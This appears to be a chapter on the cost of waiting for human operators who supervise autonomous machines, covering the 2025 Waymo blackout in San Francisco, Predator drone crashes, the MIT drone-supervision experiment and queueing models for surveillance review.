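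### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. The cars sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they should proceed, and they wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a sudden surge in requests created a backlog and delayed some answers.

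Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some signals were out by noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal and answers began to slow. Some cars waited for answers at intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or recall them to their depots.

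Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area, and Waymo counted 1,593 stops there of two minutes or more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority's summary of a city hearing (SFCTA, 2026) reported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. But as The Voice of San Francisco pointed out, some cars must have stopped more than once. Waymo says the total also includes stops for traffic and other causes, so it overstates the confirmation problem. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself.

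SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The agency does not say whether the car that blocked the ambulance was waiting for a confirmation. Another car was in the way of firefighters at the substation at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, so the queue probably does not account for every incident.

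Emergency dispatchers also had to wait when they tried to have cars moved. They made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, which took two hours and 36 minutes in total. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, Waymo said at the hearing that the surge in assistance requests, which had helped to block the streets, also slowed answers on the hotline.

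Sharing remote workers across many cities normally keeps waits short, because cars in different places rarely need help at the same time. A blackout removes that advantage. According to KQED, Waymo employed about 70 remote workers for a fleet of some 3,000 cars, but CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives 70 as the number on duty at any time. If all 829 cars had asked for help at the same moment and each answer had taken 30 seconds, the last car would have waited five and a half minutes with 70 people on duty, or about 18 minutes with a third as many. The real waits are not public, because Waymo declined at the hearing to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic.

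CBS News reported another explanation for the stalled cars, that the mobile network failed and cut them off from their base. This would make the delay a link delay rather than the result of a staff shortage. Waymo's filing does not mention a network failure, and a rise in the number of requests reaching its staff suggests that many cars were still connected. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have made delays spiral beyond what the staff shortage would cause. He also speculated that the order in which staff released the cars may have mattered, because some cars were blocking others.

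Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a co-author of the 2005 MIT report, called on the federal government to regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup staff for a catastrophic failure.

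Officials have concentrated on emergency access. A California law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds, which requires staff who are free most of the time. That month, after further gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July, San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). New federal standards to stop driverless taxis from blocking first responders were also under discussion (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026). The state regulator has yet to rule on the outage. Its September proposal covers other matters, such as permits, exemptions and airports (California Public Utilities Commission, *Track 1A Decision*, 2026).

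Waymo's main remedy was to remove the confirmation requests, which it had introduced as a precaution when its service was new and much smaller. It can now mark a region as blacked out. In ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a company director explained that cars told of a regional outage need not contact remote staff at dark signals. This resembles balking, except that the outage triggers it rather than the length of the queue. Waymo also added an internal alert for a sudden rise in such requests.

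Whether this is a good exchange depends on how often the remote workers had been preventing mistakes by the cars. The 7,000 successful crossings are not enough to determine this, because Waymo's figure does not separate the cars that had a person's confirmation from those that went ahead without it.

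## What a wait costs, and when it matters more than a failure

The harm a wait does depends on more than its length. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an armed drone that has to strike a target at a precise time. If the mission planner has left slack in the route, a wait does little harm until it uses up the slack. Any further waiting makes the drone miss its deadline, which could be very harmful if the target is strategically important. Mitchell and colleagues measured how long their simulated drones waited but not how much harm the waits did, and they recommended further research on delay cost.

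One simulation gave drones 30 seconds of slack before each target. A drone delayed by 20 seconds could still fire on time, leave on schedule and have its full slack again before the next target, but one delayed by a minute arrived as the firing window closed.

Slack also uses flying time. With 19 targets, the plan set aside nine and a half minutes for circling, about 8% of the time available if all four drones flew for the full half hour. Doubling the slack would have absorbed more of the operators' delays but left less time for reaching targets.

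### Four cost shapes

A cost shape describes how the loss grows as the delay gets longer. In the table, *d* is the total delay in minutes, from the moment a machine needs an answer until it gets one.

| Cost shape | Loss after a delay of *d* minutes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | *c* × *d*, where *c* is the cost per minute | A delivery robot stands idle |
| Free until a deadline | Nothing while *d* is within the slack *s*, then the full value *L* | A drone has to strike within a set window |
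| Decaying value | *V* × (1 − 2^(−*d*/*h*)), where *V* is the starting value and *h* is the time in which it halves | A drone has seen a vehicle that is driving away |
| Rising risk of loss | *L* × (1 − (1 − *r*)^*d*), where *r* is the chance of loss in each minute | An aircraft is flying through icing conditions |

If the loss from waiting is proportional to the length of the wait, only the total waiting time matters. Sixty robots that each wait a minute lose as much as one robot that waits an hour. If there is a deadline, the one-minute waits may do no harm, while the hour-long wait means losing everything that depended on the answer.

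When a delay reduces the value of information, the early minutes reduce it most. One minute after a sighting, a vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within one kilometre of where it was seen. After five minutes it could be anywhere within five kilometres, so the area to search is 25 times larger. If a sighting loses half its remaining value every ten minutes, it loses half its original value in the first ten minutes and a quarter in the next ten.

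When the risk of loss rises with the length of a wait, most waits end without loss, but each additional minute adds another chance of one. When the risk is small, the total chance of loss is close to *r* × *d*.

A single wait can have several of these costs. In the MIT experiment, the mission score dropped by one point for every second a drone was late back to base, which is a linear cost. Missing a target lost all its points at once, as with a deadline. Enemy hits in a danger zone came every ten seconds and counted as another linear cost, although on a real mission each hit would risk the loss of the aircraft.

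### The same delays at different costs

The effect of the cost shape is clearest when the delays stay the same. Suppose an operator takes 30 seconds on average to review a request. In the simplest queue, the mean total delay (the wait plus the review) is 1, 1.7 and 5 minutes at 50%, 70% and 90% utilisation. The chance that a delay exceeds the slack *s* is e^(−*s*/*D*), where *D* is the mean total delay.

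| | 50% utilisation | 70% utilisation | 90% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean total delay | 1 min | 1.7 min | 5 min |
| Chance of overrunning 2 minutes of slack | 14% | 30% | 67% |
| Chance of overrunning 10 minutes of slack | 0.005% | 0.2% | 14% |
| Average value lost, if value halves every 10 minutes | 6% | 10% | 26% |
| Average chance of loss, at 0.5% a minute | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

Raising an operator's utilisation from 50% to 90% multiplies a linear cost of waiting by five and the chance of overrunning two minutes of slack by about five. The chance of overrunning ten minutes of slack rises about 3,000-fold, but it starts near zero. An employer whose machines have ten minutes of slack can therefore keep an operator busy 70% of the time and miss very few deadlines. With two minutes of slack, one request in seven is late even when the operator is idle half the time.

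The average delay is not enough to predict missed deadlines. If every answer took exactly one minute, no request would overrun two minutes of slack. The queue at 50% utilisation has the same one-minute average, but 14% of requests overrun because some delays are much longer than others. At 90% utilisation, the variation reduces the number of missed deadlines. A constant five-minute delay would miss every two-minute deadline, while the queue meets a third of them. If cost rises linearly with delay, the average cost depends only on the average delay.

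This is one reason long unnoticed waits can do more harm than frequent short ones. In the MIT simulation, ten 20-second waits on the way to ten different targets would have fitted within the slack, but a single 200-second wait would probably have lost at least one target.

### Sudden failures, drift and wrong actions

The cost of a wait also depends on what went wrong and when. Mitchell and colleagues write that waiting often has no measurable cost until a discrete failure, such as bombing the wrong target, brings a large, fixed one. Waiting can cause that error under management by exception, where the drone fires unless the operator cancels the strike in time, but not under management by consent, where the drone fires only with approval. The example therefore combines the cost of a delay with the cost of a wrong action, which call for different remedies.

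A sudden failure, such as the loss of an engine, starts a wait at a definite moment. The failure may do some damage immediately, but the delay cost is only the extra loss that occurs while the machine waits for help, which a faster response reduces. If the failure destroys the machine at once, the delay cost is zero because no operator could have responded in time.

A sudden change can still go unnoticed. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004) describes an accident with the US Army's Hunter drone in which a member of the ground crew had switched off the autopilot. The pilot's display did not show whether the autopilot was on, so the pilot did not realise it was off and had no reason to respond.

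Drift has no such moment. Suppose the robot with the miscalibrated gyroscope travels at one metre a second, and the error turns it by one degree every minute. It is half a metre off course after one minute, two metres after two minutes, 13 metres after five and about 52 metres after ten. Doubling the time roughly quadruples the error, because the robot travels further while its heading gets worse. If the task tolerates a two-metre error, the wait begins after two minutes. An operator who first checks the robot after five minutes has kept it waiting for three, even if the queue was empty.

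Hiring more people to answer requests does little about drift if the machine never makes a request. The machine needs a second measurement, such as a satellite position or a known landmark, to compare with the first, and an alarm that sounds when the two disagree by more than the task allows. Regular checks by the operator also limit how long the error can grow.

A wrong action can occur without any delay, as when a drone misidentifies a vehicle and attacks it immediately. More time for review can reduce losses from such mistakes, whereas waiting longer after an engine failure usually increases the loss. An engineer who records both events as "failures" could conclude that faster answers from the operator would prevent both, even though an operator who hurries may approve more wrong attacks.

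### The Predator accidents

Investigators found both mechanical and human causes for the 1999 Predator crash in Bosnia, which Mitchell and colleagues blamed on a wait that automatic flight control could have shortened. According to Air Force News' *RQ-1 Predator accident report released* (1999), the aircraft was returning from a reconnaissance mission over Kosovo on 18 April when it had a fuel problem while descending to Tuzla. It then entered cloud and icing, and lost engine power. Its two pilots carried out the emergency procedures but could not land it safely, and it crashed in a wood four miles south of the base. The investigators found that the pilots had become too focused on flying in weather they had rarely encountered, and had not communicated well with each other.

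Mitchell and colleagues do not give the date, but the aircraft, place, year and icing match. The finding about the pilots' attention supports part of the researchers' explanation, since automatic flight control might have given the pilots more time to deal with the emergency. But Air Force News mentions no delayed command, and automatic flight control would not have fixed the fuel problem or restored engine power. The accident is therefore weak evidence that waiting alone can destroy an aircraft.

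Delay had a clearer role in a Predator crash on 28 April 2015. According to Air Combat Command's *MQ-1B Predator Accident Report Released*, an investigation found three substantially contributing factors: an improper frequency choice, a degraded ground transmitter and a delay in carrying out critical action procedures. The losses came to about $4.66 million, not all of which can be attributed to the delay, given the other two factors.

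In another Predator crash, the crew did not react to the danger in time. They were on their way to support US and Afghan troops under attack at two remote outposts. They took control of the aircraft at about 09:05 and flew it into the ground at about 09:18, despite a last-minute attempt to avoid the terrain. The Accident Investigation Board attributed the crash mainly to the pilot's "channelized attention", or concentration on one thing at the expense of others. A shorter queue would not have helped, because the crew were already in control. The delay worked like a deadline, since flying towards the terrain did no damage until it was too late to turn away.

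A later icing crash shows that noticing a problem is not always enough to prevent an accident. The crew had turned the aircraft's camera backwards and seen ice, and the aircraft's own systems had also detected it. According to the Abbreviated Accident Investigation Board, icing and turbulence made the controls erratic. The aircraft then slowed until it stalled, and it lost its link to the crew. One last burst of data showed it pointing steeply down after falling about 10,000 feet. Once the link was lost, it no longer mattered how quickly the crew responded, because no command could reach the aircraft.

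### When waiting is riskier than acting

A machine that detects a fault may be able to wait for an operator or attempt its own recovery. Let *r* be the chance of losing the machine in each minute of waiting, *d* the length of the wait in minutes, and *f* the chance that the autonomous recovery fails and loses the machine. For small risks, waiting is safer when

r × d < f

which is the same as

d < f/r

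If waiting carries a 0.5% risk of loss per minute and autonomous recovery fails 1% of the time, waiting two minutes for the operator is as risky as attempting recovery. The machine should therefore attempt recovery if the wait would be four minutes (a 2% risk), but wait for the operator if it would be only one (0.5%).

This calculation assumes that the operator's recovery always succeeds once it begins. If it fails with probability *g*, the condition for waiting becomes

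d < (f − g)/r

A 0.5% chance that the operator fails cuts the longest acceptable wait from two minutes to one. If the operator is no more reliable than the machine, even an immediate answer has no safety advantage.

Accident records are a reason not to assume that people succeed. Williams found that human factors, including poor displays and crew mistakes, contributed to 21% to 68% of military drone accidents, depending on the aircraft. They played a part in 15 of 32 Hunter accidents, nearly half of them during landing. The Hunter's pilot stood beside the runway and steered it like a model aircraft, so left and right were reversed whenever it flew towards the pilot.

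The Army's Shadow drone used a launcher and an automatic landing system instead, and human factors contributed to only five of its 24 accidents. But the landing system sometimes failed too. The two aircraft differed in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of automation. These percentages also do not give a value for *g*, because accident records leave out the times the crew recovered the aircraft. Estimating *g* requires a count of all attempts, including the successful ones.

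An operator's workload also affects the choice. If risk grows at a constant 0.5% a minute, the mean delays in the earlier queue give an average risk of 0.8% at 70% utilisation and 2.4% at 90%. At about 75% utilisation, waiting becomes riskier than an autonomous recovery that fails 1% of the time. That figure includes queueing and review time but not the time the operator takes to notice a problem. In the MIT experiment, unnoticed waits made up most of the total waiting time, so a utilisation limit that ignored them would probably be too high.

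The risk may also change during the wait. Suppose ice is building up on an aircraft, and the per-minute risk of losing it starts at zero and rises by 0.25 percentage points each minute. The total chance of loss is then about 0.1% after one minute, 2% after four and 8% after eight. A constant risk of 0.5% a minute also reaches 2% after four minutes, but only 4% after eight. Using the constant figure for the iced aircraft would overstate the risk of waits under four minutes and understate the risk of longer ones.

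These small probabilities are hard to measure. If an autonomous system completed 300 independent recoveries without a failure, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate was below about 1%. A risk of 0.5% a minute means an average of one loss per 200 minutes of waiting, but few operators of expensive aircraft would accept enough losses to measure it precisely. So engineers would have to combine accident records with simulations and compare the choices over a range of plausible probabilities.

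### Safe holding states

A safe holding state is one that a machine can enter without help and wait in at little risk. A warehouse robot can stop and switch off its motors, and a drone with plenty of fuel can circle in clear air. If holding reduces the risk from 0.5% to 0.01% a minute, the longest acceptable wait in the earlier example rises from two minutes to 100, again assuming the operator's recovery succeeds. Making it safer to wait can therefore reduce risk more than speeding up the operator's response.

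The machine also has to reach the holding state. If the attempt fails and causes a loss 0.2% of the time, the limit falls from 100 minutes to 80. The holding state may also be temporary. A drone can circle to avoid an immediate risk, for example, but the operator must respond before it runs low on fuel.

Whether a state is safe to wait in depends on the fault. Circling can give an operator time to deal with a broken camera. In icing conditions, circling lets more ice build up, so the drone should leave the cloud first. An aircraft that has lost its only engine cannot hold its height. Cummings and Mitchell note that waiting can be extremely hazardous even for an underwater vehicle, which has to surface to communicate. Mitchell and colleagues think that waiting may not be critical for a mine-clearing robot on the ground.

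A wait can harm the mission even when the vehicle is safe. Cummings and Mitchell point out that most vehicles can follow a programmed contingency plan when they do not get attention, but that the mission is likely to suffer if waits grow unexpectedly. In the MIT experiment, the drone that an operator abandoned for more than seven minutes circled safely but missed all three of its remaining targets.

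Waiting can also harm other people, as when a stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance during the San Francisco power cut. A stationary car is unlikely to crash into anything, but it should wait where it does not block the street. An engineer who calculates only the risk to the waiting machine would miss this harm.

### Many delays or a few wrong actions

Supervision tends to produce many short delays and a few very long ones. If an operator is busy 70% of the time and reviews take 30 seconds, about 50 of every 1,000 requests would take more than five minutes, and two or three would take more than ten. An autonomous machine avoids these delays, but it carries out the wrong actions that a reviewer would have stopped.

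Suppose 1% of the machine's proposals are wrong, and the operator catches all of them. If each action has two minutes of slack, supervision prevents ten wrong actions in every 1,000 but makes about 300 correct ones late. Supervision is then worthwhile only if a wrong action is more than about 30 times as harmful as a missed opportunity. An attack on the wrong vehicle could easily be that harmful, but an unnecessary photograph is unlikely to be.

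With ten minutes of slack, the operator delays only two or three correct actions too long. Preventing ten wrong actions is then worthwhile even if each would do no more harm than a missed opportunity. Only the slack differs between the two cases. A full comparison would also include the cost of employing the operator and the wrong proposals that a real reviewer misses.

Delays are also easier to measure than wrong actions. At 70% utilisation, a few hundred requests would give a useful estimate of the mean delay. If 1% of actions are wrong, the same sample would include only a few errors. A trial can therefore show clearly that autonomy saves time but give little information about how often the system makes mistakes.

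### Wrong targets in the MIT experiment

The MIT experiment had this problem. Its super active level, which fired automatically unless a person vetoed it, had the least waiting and the highest average score. Its total wait was significantly shorter than at the manual level (p = 0.022), but the differences from the active level (p = 0.053) and the passive level (p = 0.078) narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold. In the harder sessions, it scored reliably higher than the active level, but not the manual or passive levels.

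In Mitchell and colleagues' detailed results, drones sometimes destroyed targets that commanders had removed from the drones' orders. This happened most often at the manual level, less often at the super active level, and least often at the passive and active levels, which tied. Their summary instead describes the destroyed targets as friendly and says that the super active level also had more of these catastrophic events.

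Operators made only eight such errors in the whole experiment, one in the easier sessions and seven in the harder ones. The difference between sessions was statistically significant (p = 0.034), but the difference between levels of automation was not (p = 0.878). Each operator was supposed to have five opportunities to make the error, two in the easier session and three in the harder one, although the actual number depended on how the mission went. That gives about 60 opportunities, or 15 at each level of automation.

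With so few opportunities, the experiment could have missed a large difference between the levels. If a level had two errors in 15 independent opportunities, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. The opportunities were also not fully independent, because the same three people provided all of them at each level. The results therefore do not show that the veto caused more wrong strikes, or that it was as safe as the alternatives.

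When commanders withdrew a target, a red message appeared with an audible alert, usually only a short time before the drone was due to fire. At the super active level, operators correctly cancelled the action 13 times. They used the veto for only five of these, and for the other eight they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the operators understood the situation and were not just clicking the veto whenever a message appeared. They attribute the wrong strikes to complacency, saying that the operators trusted the computer to arm and fire and did not watch it closely.

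At the manual level, the operators armed and fired the weapons themselves, so complacency about automatic firing cannot explain their errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that they fired on withdrawn targets because they were too busy or because their routine of scanning the screens had become too automatic. Requiring a person to start every attack made the drones wait longer but did not prevent wrong strikes.

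The score also depended on the penalty the researchers set for these errors. Destroying a withdrawn target earned no points and lost 45, the same as bringing one drone back to base 45 seconds late. An average target was also worth 45 points, so a wrong strike lowered the score about as much as missing a target. Yet Mitchell and colleagues write that bombing a wrong target is probably far worse than missing a target or a damage assessment. They concluded that the passive level, with its timeline and no automatic firing, probably offered the best balance of cost and performance, partly because it had tied for the fewest wrong strikes. A higher penalty would favour the passive level over the super active level in these sessions, but with only eight errors, another group of operators could easily reverse that advantage.

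## Measuring the cost of delay in surveillance

In the MIT experiment, the researchers chose how many points to deduct for a delay, so the score could not measure the loss the same delay would cause on a real mission. That loss is easier to measure in surveillance, where it comes from the time between an event and the moment someone who can respond learns of it. For example, a guard may catch a thief if he hears of the break-in as it starts, but not if he hears an hour later. A planner who can estimate how often break-ins happen, and how the loss grows with time, can calculate the loss from a gap between observations.

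Mitchell and colleagues credited Michael Freed and his co-workers with quantifying this cost for drone surveillance. Freed's group at NASA's Ames Research Center was developing a small helicopter that could patrol a set of sites without a pilot. *Human-Interaction Challenges in UAV-Based Autonomous Surveillance* (Freed, Harris and Shafto, 2004) introduced a model for getting the most valuable information from the helicopter's patrols. *Design, Integration, and Flight Test Results for an Autonomous Surveillance Helicopter* (Whalley, Freed and colleagues, 2005) set out the cost measure and used it to compare people with a route-planning program.

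### The expected cost of ignorance

The measure treats each look at a site as the end of a period in which the user did not know what was happening there. For a period between looks at times *t*₁ and *t*₂, the expected cost of ignorance (ECI) is

ECI(*t*₁, *t*₂) = ∫ *p*(*t*) × cost(*t*₂ − *t*) d*t*, from *t* = *t*₁ to *t* = *t*₂

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability density of the event, or roughly the chance per minute that it happens at time *t*. The function cost(*d*) gives the loss if *d* minutes pass between the event and the intervention. A break-in between two looks goes unseen until the second, so the earlier it happens, the longer the delay. The integral adds up the losses for all possible starting times, each weighted by its probability.

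The cost of a patrol is the sum of these figures over every period and every site. Its value is the cost of never looking minus the cost of the patrol. A good patrol may therefore visit some sites much more often than others and skip some entirely, whereas a travelling salesman has to visit every town once.

The user has to supply both functions. For a forest fire, Whalley and colleagues suggest an S-shaped cost curve, because fires tend to start slowly, spread quickly and then slow down as they run out of fuel. The people best able to judge the curve's shape are experts on fire, who may not be mathematicians. If they get it wrong, the program will optimize the schedule for the wrong costs.

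The formula also counts delay only until the drone looks, although the cost depends on when someone intervenes. These times are the same only if the response starts immediately. If a person first spends *h* minutes reviewing the image, the cost of each event becomes cost(*t*₂ + *h* − *t*), which includes the human delay.

### People against a route planner

Whalley and colleagues built 243 test scenarios by combining five features, each with three settings. There were 4, 8 or 16 sites, and the distance between them was 0.2%, 2% or 20% of the vehicle's range. The sites were spread evenly, gathered in one clump or split between two clumps. The last two features were the variation between sites in maximum loss and in how fast the loss grew.

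The program used 2-opt, which starts with a random route and keeps exchanging segments to improve it until no exchange helps. The researchers adapted the method to allow repeated visits and to calculate travel times from a mathematical model of the helicopter. Five people used a mouse to plan routes for the same kind of scenario, on a map whose symbols showed each site's importance and urgency. They knew the task well but had no training in strategy, and they had no time limit.

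People generally beat the program on the largest maps, especially when there were many sites or the sites were clumped together. Their biggest advantage in any combination of conditions was 22%. On the medium and small maps, the program usually matched people or beat them by at most 5%. When sites are close together, travel takes little time, so the order of visits probably matters less. On a large map, a poor route wastes much more flying time, and 2-opt can get stuck on a route that no single exchange improves, even though a better route exists.

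These results look less favourable to automation than the remark in *Intelligent Autonomous Surveillance of Many Targets with Few UAVs* (Freed, Fitzgerald and Harris, 2005) that computers are often better than people at choosing surveillance paths. The two are compatible if "often" refers to the smaller maps, where the program was slightly ahead. The comparison used five people and one simple algorithm, so it is weak evidence of how people would do against a better planner.

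The study also did not measure how long people took to plan or how hard they found it, which matters most here, though participants seem to have found the work dull and laborious. In flight tests, the program typically worked out a complete route in tens of milliseconds. If a new site appears during the flight and a person has to replan, the drone follows an outdated route until the person finishes, and an improvement of a few per cent may not justify the wait.

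In the flight tests, the engineers deliberately included a small delay. The operator clicked on sites on a map, and the helicopter flew between them at up to five metres a second, stopping for five seconds at each to send back images. The software could have redirected the helicopter as soon as the operator added a site, but the engineers found this disruptive. Because the sites were close together, they had the helicopter finish observing its current site first. For sites far apart, the same rule could cause a delay of minutes, and the ECI would measure how much that delay mattered.

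### Revisit time and review time

Suppose the loss rises steadily with time and an event is equally likely at any moment. If a drone revisits a site every *T* minutes, an event goes unseen for *T*/2 minutes on average. A review of *h* minutes makes the average delay

*T*/2 + *h*

With a visit every 20 minutes, an event goes unseen for 10 minutes on average, and a five-minute review raises the delay to 15. With a visit every two minutes, the same review raises the average delay from one minute to six. The review makes the delay 1.5 times as long in the first case and six times as long in the second.

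Review time affects what is worth buying. Making ten times as many visits cuts the average delay by 90% without review, from 10 minutes to one, but by only 60% with a five-minute review, from 15 minutes to six. If the site already gets a visit every two minutes, doubling the number of drones saves only half a minute more, whereas cutting the review to one minute saves four.

When the loss does not rise steadily, the same five-minute delay can do very different amounts of harm. The second row of the table below is for information that loses half its remaining value every ten minutes, such as the position of a moving vehicle. The third row is for a fire that does half its maximum damage by 20 minutes, with cost(*d*) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*d* − 20)/3)).

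| How the loss grows | Visit every 20 min, no review | Visit every 20 min, 5-min review | Visit every 2 min, no review | Visit every 2 min, 5-min review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily (average delay) | 10 min | 15 min | 1 min | 6 min |
| Fast at first (share of value lost) | 46% | 62% | 7% | 34% |
| S-shaped (share of maximum damage) | 10% | 27% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

For the moving vehicle, the review reduces value by 16 percentage points with slow sensing and 27 with fast sensing. For the fire, the review does more harm with slow sensing. If someone checks every two minutes, a five-minute review does little harm because the fire is still small, but after a long gap between checks, those five minutes may come just as the fire starts to spread quickly. Human delay is the largest share of total delay when sensing is fast, but whether it also does the most harm then depends on how harm grows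 with total delay.

Many planning methods count only the first part of the delay. *A Heuristic Method for Task Selection in Persistent ISR Missions*, a US Air Force officer's thesis on long surveillance missions, scores a drone by the time between visits to each task, weighted by priority. This score resembles the steady-loss example without the review. A planner using it could keep adding drones long after the reviewer has become the main cause of delay.

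### Backlogs and false alarms

More frequent visits also produce more images, so images wait longer for review. Suppose one analyst watches three sites and takes 30 seconds on average to review an image. The simple queue model gives the following averages.

| Time between visits | Images per hour | Analyst's utilisation | Time until the next image | Queue and review | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
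| 4 min | 45 | 38% | 2.0 min | 0.8 min | 2.8 min |
| 3 min | 60 | 50% | 1.5 min | 1.0 min | 2.5 min |
| 2 min | 90 | 75% | 1.0 min | 2.0 min | 3.0 min |
| 1.6 min | 113 | 94% | 0.8 min | 8.0 min | 8.8 min |

If the drone visits more often than about once every three minutes, the analyst learns of events later. The queue would be shorter if the drone kept to a regular timetable, but the analyst could still handle only 120 images an hour.

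Software can reduce analysts' load by passing on only suspicious images, but when real events are rare, most of its alerts will be false. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a real event, and the software flags 95% of real events and 1% of everything else. Out of 10,000 images, it flags about 100 harmless ones and usually the real one. An analyst who spends three minutes on each alert needs about five hours to check them all.

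If 25 alerts arrive each hour and the analyst clears 20, a backlog of 40 alerts builds up over an eight-hour shift. The last alert waits two hours, and the average alert during the shift waits about one hour. A drone that visits every two minutes adds very little to this delay. Halving the number of false alarms would remove the backlog without adding another analyst.

The usual way to get fewer false alarms is to make the software less sensitive, which also makes it miss more real events. With repeated visits, a miss delays the discovery of an event that is still going on but does not rule it out. If the software misses a fraction *q* of events on each visit, and the misses are independent, the average extra delay is

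*T* × *q*/(1 − *q*)

If a drone misses 20% of events on each visit, detection takes an average of half a minute longer when it returns every two minutes and five minutes longer when it returns every 20. A system with fast sensing can therefore use stricter alert criteria with little added delay, and may get faster answers overall because fewer alerts wait in the queue. These figures assume that misses are independent across visits, which may not hold. An intruder hidden from one camera angle may stay hidden on every visit, and an event that ends between visits can't be detected on the next one.

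Some systems send a drone to investigate an alarm, so delay occurs in the patrol as well as in the analyst's queue. *Bounding Procedures for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2011) models a perimeter with ground sensors that cannot distinguish nuisances from threats. When a sensor goes off, a drone flies there and circles while a remote operator steers its camera and decides which it is. The longer the drone stays, the more the operator learns, but the patrol stops in the meantime. The problem is how long the drone should stay, given how often alarms occur. *UAV Routing for Enhancing the Performance of a Classifier-in-the-loop* (2023) extends this to a whole route, selecting the order of the sites and the time spent at each. It discounts what the operator learns at a site according to the time between visits.

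Both models assume that a longer look helps. Bertuccelli and Cummings, in *Operator Choice Modeling for Collaborative UAV Visual Search Tasks*, mention earlier experiments in which operators' chance of detecting a target could fall as they spent more time searching. Hard images probably take longer and produce more mistakes, so this does not prove that looking longer makes people worse. Still, it suggests that an operator who has already spent a long time on an image may do better to set it aside. Bertuccelli and Cummings studied this option, in which the operator puts a difficult image back in the queue and looks at it again later.

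### Looking again while the operator decides

A drone that has photographed an object may need to return for a better view, but the operator must first examine the image to determine this. Meir Pachter, Swaroop Darbha, Phillip Chandler and Anouck Girard studied this problem in connection with COUNTER, a US Air Force Research Laboratory project on small drones in cities. A drone at about 1,000 feet finds suspicious objects, and smaller ones at about 100 feet inspect them. If a small drone flies on while it waits for an answer, returning takes at least twice as long as the operator's delay. Circling near the object lets it return quickly but uses endurance it may need for other objects.

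Pachter, Darbha and Chandler (2007), in *Sequential Inspection Using Loitering*, calculated how long to circle. The drone has a reserve of *c* seconds and *n* objects left to inspect. At each object it sets a limit *u* on its wait. If the operator answers within the limit, the drone takes a second look, which earns one point. Otherwise it moves on and cannot come back. The best expected score is

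V(*c*, *n*) = the maximum over *u* of { P(*u*) × V(*c* − *u*, *n* − 1) + ∫ [1 + V(*c* − *τ*, *n* − 1)] *f*(*τ*) d*τ*, from *τ* = 0 to *τ* = *u* }

P(*u*) is the chance that the operator has still not answered after *u* seconds, and *f*(*τ*) is the probability density of the delay *τ*. The first term covers the case in which the drone gives up after *u* seconds and earns no point. The second covers an answer after *τ* seconds, which earns a point and leaves *c* − *τ* seconds for the remaining objects. A computer works backwards from the last object, where the drone has no reason to save time. The drone stores the results in a table and looks up its limit from its reserve and the number of objects remaining.

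The tests covered up to 20 objects, a reserve of up to 1,000 units and operator delays spread evenly up to 200 units. Changing the distribution of delays made little difference as long as the maximum stayed the same. Underestimating the maximum led to significantly fewer second looks, while overestimating it did almost no harm, so a designer who is unsure of the maximum should overestimate it.

Pachter and colleagues also report that when the reserve is smaller than the longest possible delay, the best waiting limit gets shorter as the number of objects grows. This is hard to reconcile with their own equation. In a case with two objects, a reserve of 100 seconds, and delays spread evenly between 0 and 200 seconds, a drone that will wait up to 100 seconds at the first object can expect 0.625 second looks. The expected number falls to 0.53 if the drone gives up after 50 seconds, and to 0.5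 if it skips the first object. Waiting longest is best because, with evenly spread delays, an answer becomes more likely with every second of silence, so the drone gains nothing by leaving to start a new wait elsewhere.

Leaving early makes sense when an operator answers either quickly or very late. Suppose half the answers take ten seconds and the rest take 200. With the same 100-second reserve and ten objects, a drone that leaves after ten seconds gets a second look at five objects on average. A drone that always stays until it gets an answer or runs out of reserve gets a second look at only about one, because the first slow answer uses up the rest of the reserve. Operators in the MIT experiment behaved more like this. Most waits were short, but unnoticed requests could wait for minutes, so silence from such an operator suggests that the request has gone unseen.

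In this model, any answer from the operator leads to a second look. *Operator Aided Decision Processes for UAVs in a Stochastic Environment* (Baker, Girard and colleagues, 2008) instead makes the decision depend on the answer and on how often the operator is wrong. The operator looks for a feature such as a weapon or explosive, with given probabilities of detecting one that is there and of raising a false alarm. The drone returns if the cost of doing so is below a threshold, which depends on the operator's answer and delay, the fuel left, the number of objects remaining and what a second look is expected to reveal.

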